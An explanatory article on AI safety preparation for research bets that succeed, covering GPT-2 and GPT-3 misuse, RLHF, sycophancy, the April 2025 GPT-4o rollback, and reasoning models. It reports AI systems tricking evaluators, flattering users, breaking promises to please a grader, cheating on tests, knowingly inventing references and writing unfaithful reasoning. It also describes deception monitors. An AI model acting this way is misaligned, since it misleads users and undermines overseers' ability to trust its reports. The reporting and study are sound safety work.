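# Safety preparation for AI research bets that unexpectedly succeed

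## What counts as an unlikely bet, and how to date the preparation for it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) run many research projects and expect many of them to fail. Occasionally a project that few specialists believed in succeeds, and the company has a powerful new system whose dangers nobody has tested for. Safety preparation for such a project means working out in advance what could go wrong, and building tests and safeguards before people start to use the result. This work is hard to justify paying for because much of it is wasted if the project fails, as most people expected.

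### How research directions compete

A research direction needs researchers and compute (processing time on specialised chips), and AI companies never have enough compute. In the late 2010s OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, divided both among several ideas about how to build a generally capable machine, one of which was language models. Dario Amodei, then a research director there and now the head of its rival Anthropic, recalled some of the others on the Dwarkesh Podcast: robotics, reasoning as a problem separate from language, and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and numerical reward) on games such as Dota.

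Specialists at OpenAI guessed wrong about which idea would succeed. Ilge Akkaya joined the company's robotics team because she thought robots were the way forward, and in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* she admits she has been wrong several times since. Her colleague Noam Brown adds that much of the research behind one later success failed, and that the leadership kept funding it anyway. A company may also cancel a project that works well. OpenAI cancelled its video generator Sora because it was short of compute and had other priorities, though its president, Greg Brockman, still calls Sora amazing technology in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

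A *low-prior bet* is a research project that, when a company funds it, most informed people expect to fail. ("Prior" is the statistical term for the probability given to something before seeing the evidence.) It can be any size, from a two-person side project to one that uses half the company's chips. A company that funds many such bets can still be likely to see at least one succeed. If it runs twenty independent projects, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent. A safety team could therefore be right to doubt each project and still have an 88 per cent chance of facing at least one success.

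### Language models, training, release and evaluation

A large language model is a program that estimates which word comes next in a text. It can write whole pages by adding its guess to the text and guessing again. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. During training, a computer compares the model's guesses with the actual next words in a huge collection of text and adjusts the parameters to improve the guesses. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text on 8 million web pages.

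Release means any step that gives outsiders access to a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy, alter and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Developers can instead keep the weights and offer access over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets them watch what customers do and cut them off.

Evaluation means giving a model tasks and scoring its answers. For example, GPT-2 scored 70.7 per cent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7 per cent, and people score above 92 per cent. Safety evaluations use the same method to test for capabilities or behaviour that the developer hopes the model doesn't have.

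### Four dates and two intervals

*First success* is the date when a project's team first sees convincing evidence that the project works. This can be well before anyone outside the team hears about it. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022 and that its importance was obvious from the first conversation with it, but OpenAI didn't launch the model until March 2023.

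The *warning date* is the date on which someone first states a given risk of the method in a document that others can cite. *First use* is the date on which people outside the team that built the system first use it. They may be colleagues in the same company or they may be the public, and one has to say which. The *readiness date* is the date from which, for that particular risk, there exists either a test that can stop a release or a safeguard that works. Two intervals follow:

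- lead time = first use − warning date
- readiness gap = readiness date − first use

A positive lead time means someone had stated the risk before people used the system. A positive readiness gap means people were using the system before the safeguard existed. Suppose a researcher describes a risk in January 2020, the public gets the system in January 2023, and the company has a working test in July 2024. The lead time is 36 months, but the readiness gap is still 18 months. Their sum, 54 months, is the total time from warning to safeguard.

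The two intervals differ because testing for a risk takes much more than the paragraph needed to state it. A tester needs a system capable enough to show the behaviour and a way of scoring it, and someone with authority must already have decided at what score the release will be called off. Specialists can describe a danger for years without having all of that, as happened with prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). People disagree about how much of the work can be done before a capable system exists.

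### The bet on scaling up language models

For GPT-2, OpenAI kept the design of its first GPT model, from 2018, almost unchanged but made it more than ten times larger and used more than ten times the data. Amodei had seen this approach work at an earlier employer, the Chinese search company Baidu, where his team found that speech recognition improved along smooth curves as they added data and computing power (Big Technology, 2025). Researchers use the term "scaling laws" for such predictable improvements from more compute, more data and larger models, without any new method.

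*Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) describes the demonstration that convinced Amodei. Someone gave GPT-2 five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth sentence in English only, and the model produced French. The translation was terrible, perhaps worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. Amodei and his allies thought the program had picked up a pattern without any training in translation, and they expected a larger one to translate well, while other people saw a bad translation bot. For Amodei and his allies, the first success therefore came no later than February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2.

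Training GPT-2 cost about $50,000, according to a public estimate cited by Clark (2024) in *Import AI 375*. GPT-3 was to be a hundredfold scale-up costing tens of millions of dollars, and OpenAI gave Amodei 50 to 60 per cent of its compute to build it, according to Big Technology. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, quoted by henryaj in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, reports that Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for the new model. Many OpenAI researchers doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up gradually, which they considered more scientific and predictable. Other leaders backed Amodei, and he got his way.

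The term "low-prior bet" fits the field as a whole better than it fits OpenAI's leaders, who presumably did not expect to lose when they committed half of the company's chips. Within OpenAI, "many" researchers had doubts, which does not mean that most did. Doubt was more widespread outside the company. In 2020, when some users already had access to GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that the scaling hypothesis was so unpopular, and so hard to prove in advance, that few organisations were likely to change course even then. This is better evidence than anything the winners have said since, because Gwern wrote it before the outcome was known.

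### GPT-2: the misuse OpenAI feared and what it found

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version of the model, with 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million). It listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It also allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate". OpenAI then adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions at intervals and using the time between them to study the effects. The 355-million version came out in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November.

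Many people disliked this decision. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, recalls that critics saw it as odd marketing or a breach of academic norms. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) presented a case for release, a side of the question that it said had received little careful thought. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI staged the release of its own model, Grover, asked in MIT Technology Review "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark argued that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

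OpenAI and its partners did take measurements during the nine months. In its August follow-up, OpenAI reported that partners at Cornell University had found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In November OpenAI added credibility scores out of ten by model size: 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

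Detection went less well. OpenAI estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, but its best detector in November caught about 95 per cent of the text the full model generated. Suppose one article in a hundred is synthetic and a detector judges 95 per cent of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so about five in six flags would be false. OpenAI said the detector was not good enough to use alone.

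OpenAI still released the full model, because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and the step from 6.72 to 6.91 looked small. But its monitoring was weak, since it could not see what people did with the weights on their own computers, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat. In a staged release, the developer judges each model against the last one released, so a series of small steps can end at a model that it would not have released in one go. Withholding the model was also becoming less useful. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Clark now suspects that the slow release provoked some of the replications.

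### GPT-3: the misuse that came

In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside customers through an API, as a private beta. OpenAI said it chose an API instead of releasing the weights partly because of its experience with GPT-2. Malicious use is hard to prevent once a model's weights are public, it argued, but a company that controls access can stop it. OpenAI said it would cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalisation or covert political campaigns. By September 2020, it also required a review of every application before launch.

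Controlling access also let the company see how people used the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, of which only spam was on the 2019 list. Early on, OpenAI capped the length of the model's output because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot study later showed that such caps did little to reduce violations.

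Other problems were missing from the list. Clark thinks the most disruptive use of language models up to 2024 was probably low-grade text that people generate to make money online, which requires no malice. None of the four misuses involved computer code either. GPT-3's ability to write simple Python programs surprised Amodei, who put the share of Python in the training data at 1 per cent or less. By 2022 OpenAI had to think about malware from Codex, its model for writing code. Somebody outside OpenAI may have written these risks down earlier, but OpenAI did not list them, even though it had the model and a reason to look.

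In the same 2022 article, OpenAI admitted that it had at first viewed GPT-3 as an internal research artifact rather than a product, and so had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. This admission matters more than any single misuse because developers have to do that filtering before training, while the project is still a bet.

Outside funders also increased their support mostly after the success. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book, gives estimates of over $100 million in each of 2021 and 2022 for AI safety research backed by the effective altruism movement, up from an average of less than half that over the previous seven years. Hao attributes the increase partly to the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and partly to new money from technology billionaires.

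The table applies the dating scheme to three pairs of risk and model. First use means use by outsiders, and the warnings come from OpenAI's documents.

| Risk and model | Warning date | First use | Readiness date | Lead time | Readiness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles, full GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 (public) | None: detector too weak to use alone | 9 months | Still open |
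| Misleading news articles, GPT-3 | February 2019 | June 2020 (private beta) | June to September 2020: access control and review | 16 months | 0 to 3 months |
| Racist role-play, GPT-3 | March 2022 at the latest | June 2020 (private beta) | March 2022 at the latest: content classifiers | −21 months at worst | 21 months at most |

The first two rows have the same warning but differ in almost everything else, because OpenAI kept control of GPT-3 and gave up control of GPT-2. The assessment in the second row is also generous, because it relies on OpenAI's own claim that access control worked as a safeguard.

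### Limits of the method

The date of the first warning depends on how broadly the risk is worded. OpenAI had worked on the malicious use of AI in general since 2018, so a broader wording would make the first two warning dates a year earlier. OpenAI was also worried about "abusive language" in 2019. Read broadly, that phrase might cover racist role-play, which would turn a negative lead time into a positive one. Comparisons between cases are fair only if the risks are worded about equally narrowly.

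Hindsight also makes old warnings look better than they were. Clark judges that everything on the 2019 list did happen, but mostly with much better systems, far later than OpenAI expected and with less effect. OpenAI had run an experiment on synthetic news articles and none on impersonation, yet a reader who knows what followed will give it equal credit for both warnings. Memory is also unreliable. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei dates his memo on scaling, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", to 2017, but then says he wrote it when the first GPT model had just come out, which was in 2018.

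Researchers who abandon a research direction seldom publish an account of it, let alone of the safety work they did or skipped, so nearly all the known cases are successes. These cases can show how late a safeguard came, but not how much effort a company would have wasted by preparing equally well for every bet that failed. Anyone arguing for more preparation has to account for that wasted effort.

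The date of first success is often secret. Outsiders know roughly when GPT-4 finished training because Brockman has talked about it, but there is no such account for most models. Outsiders can calculate lead time and the readiness gap without that date, but they can't tell how long a company had a working system to test before anyone else could use it. For GPT-4, that period was about half a year.

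## Training on human feedback

A language model such as GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, and a likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model further on people's judgements of its answers, until it mostly writes what they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the modern version in 2017 as safety research, and ChatGPT used it five years later. The researchers behind this bet were looking for dangers from the start, and OpenAI's announcement of the method already described one.

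### How the method works

Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate good answers that people have written to a set of prompts. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and a paid rater picks the best one. Raters compare answers instead of scoring them because people find comparison easier in some tasks, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

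Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score r, and a computer adjusts the network until the scores fit the raters' choices through this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Equal scores predict that raters will split evenly between two answers. A one-point lead predicts that 73 per cent will choose the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead predicts that 88 per cent will. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.

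Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the computer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- x is a prompt and y is an answer that the model writes to it.
- π is the model in training (its "policy"), meaning the probability it gives to each possible answer. π₀ is the same model before this stage began.
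- r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E takes the average over many prompts and answers.
- KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted. It is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the answers that the model now writes, and it is zero if nothing has changed.
- β sets the price of drifting.

If the model has become ten times as likely to give a certain answer as it was at the start, and β is 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. Developers apply this penalty because the reward model was trained on answers close to those of the starting model, and its scores are less reliable for very different answers.

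### From safety research to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, had been writing about the idea since 2015. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), he recalls that most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. By his account, RLHF was a bet that seemed unlikely to succeed, but he helped develop the method and wrote the account after it had succeeded.

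The 2017 experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. About 900 such choices taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Making them took less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI presented the work as a step towards safe AI, because a hand-written goal that is slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour.

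Applying the method to language took longer. Christiano and a colleague built a prototype with an older kind of language model in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Another team at OpenAI completed a first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and Christiano's team followed it with a system for summarising text that seemed ready for production. Christiano says his timetable for this work was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI then used the method for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. On 30 November 2022 it launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, and OpenAI (2022) described the new model as InstructGPT's "sibling model".

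By then OpenAI knew that RLHF worked, but it did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit. That autumn it had decided to shelve the chatbot in favour of more specialised products, but it changed its mind in November after those products failed to catch on internally, according to press accounts that Willison (2025) quotes. John Schulman, whose team Christiano believes built ChatGPT, expected it to gain a following, but a much smaller one than it got. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Many employees did not notice the launch, including some who worked on safety.

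Training on human feedback succeeded technically before it succeeded commercially, which gave OpenAI time to prepare. Its researchers had convincing results on text about two years before ChatGPT's release, but they had only about half a year to prepare for GPT-4's. A safety team could have used those two years to build tests if it had known that hundreds of millions of people would use the resulting product.

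### Warnings from 2017 to 2023

In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI described training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The person judging it saw only video, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. OpenAI warned that such training can produce agents with "policies that trick the evaluators", but did not report how often this happened. The fix was also specific to judging depth, and would not help people recognize a persuasive wrong answer from a chatbot.

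Measuring the general problem is expensive because it requires fresh human ratings at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold" scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs. Then they optimised a language model's answers for the small model's score and tracked the gold score.

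The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept improving. This is over-optimisation: past some point, answers that score better are actually worse. If d is the square root of the KL drift, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, two curves fit the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b · log d)

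In best-of-n, the language model is unchanged. It writes n answers, and the reward model picks one. The formula puts the peak gain at d = a/2b, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

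Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but the penalty for drifting left the gold score about the same for any given amount of drift. The penalty therefore acted like stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might give a different result. A developer still has to know when to stop, and the score being optimised does not show this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods that omit the reward model and train directly on people's comparisons. The weakness of Gao and colleagues' experiment is that its gold standard was itself a program, so it shows how a measure diverges from its target but not how far real raters' approval departs from what is good for them.

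One way training on human feedback can go wrong is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, suggested in 2021 that training on human judgements would produce answers that appeal to people but are wrong. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., December 2022) measured sycophancy with artificial tests in which the user first states an opinion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more ordinary requests.

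All five assistants were sycophantic. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to have written it.

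To find the cause of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected from raters. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and calculated which features predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that a rater would prefer an answer by more than about 6 per cent, and raters also favoured truthful answers. When they optimised answers harder against the reward model for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Human preferences therefore explain part of the sycophancy, but probably not all of it.

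### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had issued several updates to its personality and helpfulness. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began rolling out another update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

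OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

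Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these vague concerns and launched the model.

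The A/B test was poor evidence on this question because, like the new training signal, it recorded whether users were pleased. In the terms of Gao and colleagues, OpenAI was checking for over-optimisation with a measure closely related to the score it had optimised.

OpenAI had tests that could stop a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. It measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and researchers were studying emotional reliance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy. Test material was also freely available, since Sharma and colleagues had published their code and data in October 2023. Their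 tests might have missed a model that fuels anger, but they would at least have given the uneasy testers a measurement to cite.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had kept control of the model's weights, which it had not done with GPT-2.

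On 2 May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These were commitments, so the measures were ready in May 2025 at the earliest.

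| Risk as worded | Warning date | First use (public) | Lead time | Readiness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training produces agents that trick evaluators | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 65 months | At least 29 months |
| Sycophancy in language models | December 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | −1 month | At least 29 months |
| Sycophancy in language models | December 2022 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 28 months | At least 1 week |

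The top row understates how unprepared OpenAI was, because a sycophancy test covers only one way of tricking an evaluator. The bottom row understates it further, because it treats an old problem as if it had begun with one bad update. OpenAI still had time it could have used, since a measurement of the behaviour had been published 28 months before the update. It committed to a test after about a week of public embarrassment.

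### Did RLHF research help safety?

Some people who worry about AI risk think Christiano should never have developed RLHF, because it made language models useful enough to sell and so sped up the race to build more powerful ones. He defended the work in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that researchers can hardly work on the harder problems of controlling AI until somebody has implemented the basic solution and seen how it fails. More ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a reward model that learns from expensive judgements.

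Christiano also thought the commercial effect was small. He believed that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. He replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. He added that Anthropic was the only other company that had set up RLHF, and that it hardly counted as independent because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

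Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation. He also cited two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 used RLHF in the full sense, and the comparisons he had seen showed real but modest differences between the two. Other commenters noted that the models might also differ in their training data. Habryka countered with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he thought was unviable as a product because of its aggressive behaviour. His argument depends on Gwern's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF.

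Christiano and Habryka came closer together as their exchange went on, though nobody has a way to check their numbers. Habryka was counting total AI investment, which he put at $200 to 500 billion a year, and Christiano could accept that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5 per cent to that. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks. Since Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, his figures imply that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by a month or two.

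Another critic in the discussion argued that Christiano's work did no good if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing AI if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters. His reply is fair, but it applies equally to the harm, and he accepted that one has to weigh the benefit against the harm.

Christiano's best argument has held up reasonably well. Building RLHF did make its failures measurable, since Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's InstructGPT setting for their experiments and Sharma and colleagues needed finished assistants. But OpenAI did not develop a release test from such measurements before April 2025. Christiano conceded that he had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, and was wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. He admitted that safety researchers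 could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something that did not need such large models.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Christiano argued for studying capable systems partly because they would show interesting forms of reward hacking and deception, and by 2026 they did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a model can learn to pursue its grader's approval instead of what its developers intended, which the paper calls reward-seeking. The grader is whatever scores the model's answers, whether a reward model or an automatic test. Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that pursues approval behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

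The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other documents. For one copy of the model, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For a second copy, they swapped the two preferences. They trained each copy on its documents instead of putting the claims in a prompt, because a capable model might recognise a prompt as a test.

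They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. The model could not finish the task without that tool. The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, without safety training. The late snapshot broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of this belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

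Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four snapshots, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so it had not simply become more obedient to authority. The method also gave the expected result on a model that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on programming tests. That model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

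All the evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The o3 snapshots also lacked the safety training that might have changed the result. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to solve sycophancy with more tests, because a model that seeks reward can do well on a sycophancy test when it believes the grader rewards candour, and flatter people when it believes otherwise. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the technique could also measure sycophancy and was told that it probably could, but that the team had not explored such uses much.

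## Reasoning models: whether the written reasoning can be trusted

A developer trying to catch a model that seeks its grader's approval would like to see why the model acts as it does. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, seemed to offer that chance. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, often pages of intermediate steps in more or less ordinary language. Researchers still disagree about how much these steps reveal.

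### How the bet looked from inside OpenAI

Noam Brown built programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy, and they did far better when they could compute before each move. He says in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that the benefit was like making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. The language models of 2021 answered immediately. Late that year, before he joined OpenAI, Brown told its co-founder Ilya Sutskever that human-level AI was far away because nobody had a general way to make language models reason. He expected that problem to take at least a decade, according to TubeGraph's machine-written summary of Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1* (2024). Sutskever agreed that something was missing but thought finding it might not be that hard.

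Brown did not know that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it. Their early attempts did not produce a reasoning model, though Brown thinks they had some success and that later work built on them. He also thinks that a model as weak as GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing from extra thinking, so this bet could succeed only after the bet on scaling had. Many of the researchers had a different goal. They expected to run out of training text before they ran out of chips, so they wanted to use reinforcement learning to get more out of the same data. A risk assessment based on that goal would have treated the project as a way to save data.

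Hunter Lightman, who had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to teach models mathematics, was less confident than Brown. He doubted that he would ever see a language model change course halfway through a problem, since it only predicts one word after another. Then the team trained a model that beat all of its special-purpose maths systems. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he found places in the model's working where it got stuck, wrote that something was wrong and looked for another approach. The team had often discussed how to build in this ability, which it called backtracking, but the ability appeared without any special design once they let the model write for longer.

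In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says the first results that gave him confidence came in mid-2023, from a project called RLSlow. Brown was convinced in October or November of that year. By these dates, OpenAI had between ten and fifteen months from first success to public release, compared with about half a year for GPT-4.

But not everyone who saw the evidence found it convincing. Brown recalls arguments about whether the method would work outside a few subjects and whether it deserved compute that other projects wanted. One colleague, who thought OpenAI was overrating the discovery, left for a competitor during this period and changed their mind only when o1 came out and their new co-workers were alarmed. A safety team that waited for agreement inside the company would have lost much of its preparation time.

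### How checkable problems produce long reasoning

The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Brown's example is a Sudoku puzzle, where a solver can try many possibilities and recognise the right one. More thinking time does not help someone who doesn't know a fact, such as the capital of Bhutan.

OpenAI keeps the details of its training secret, but a simple version of the general procedure works as follows. The model writes, say, 16 attempts at a maths problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution. A right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The computer then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

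advantage = r − average reward of the 16 attempts

If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. The adjustment applies to every word of an attempt, including the working. If attempts in which the model checks its steps succeed more often, checking becomes more common, although nobody rewarded it directly. Checking also makes the working longer, so each answer needs more inference compute.

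The reward depends only on the final answer, so the written reasoning can be incomplete or irrelevant as long as the answer is right. The reasoning starts out readable because the model first learned to write from human text, but nothing in this training procedure keeps it readable or makes it an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

### What researchers knew before o1

Language models were writing out their reasoning before reasoning models existed. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes a few problems with worked solutions. A large model then writes out steps for new problems too, and gets more of them right. That August, the researcher Tamera Lanham proposed using such text for oversight. Developers would get models to do as much of their thinking as possible in words, and check those words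 for signs of bad intentions.

Two groups tested the weak point of this plan in 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples of multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always (A), and then asked them new questions. The models leaned towards (A) even when it was wrong, wrote plausible arguments for it, and almost never mentioned the pattern. Because the experimenters had planted the pattern, they knew it was the real cause of the answers and could see that the explanations left it out.

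Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model could not have depended much on what it had written. How much models depended on their reasoning varied greatly between tasks, and on most of the tasks the larger, more capable models depended on it less.

Both groups used models that developers had not trained to reason at length, so a specialist in 2024 could reasonably wonder whether the results would carry over to reasoning models. That training might make the written reasoning more faithful, since the model would rely on it to solve hard problems. But the tests were easy to repeat, and for most of a year OpenAI had a working reasoning model it could run them on.

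### What OpenAI tested before release

The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the report on safety tests released with o1-preview, describes a first attempt to monitor the model's reasoning. Researchers gave GPT-4o o1-preview's reasoning and final answers and told it to look for deception, which meant giving users information the model knew was false or leaving out something crucial. The monitor was right 92 per cent of the time on a small set of examples. The researchers then ran it on 102,443 answers to synthetic prompts.

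The monitor flagged 811 of o1-preview's answers, or 0.79 per cent. In 389 of these, the model had made something up and its reasoning contained some evidence that it knew. Typically a user had asked for references, which o1-preview could not look up. In one conversation about brownie recipes, it wrote in its reasoning that it could not retrieve web addresses and should therefore write plausible ones. It then gave the user a list of nonexistent recipes. Of the other flagged answers, 183 were honest errors, 18 hid the model's own doubts, and 221 were mostly harmless. The monitor found no case in which o1-preview deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

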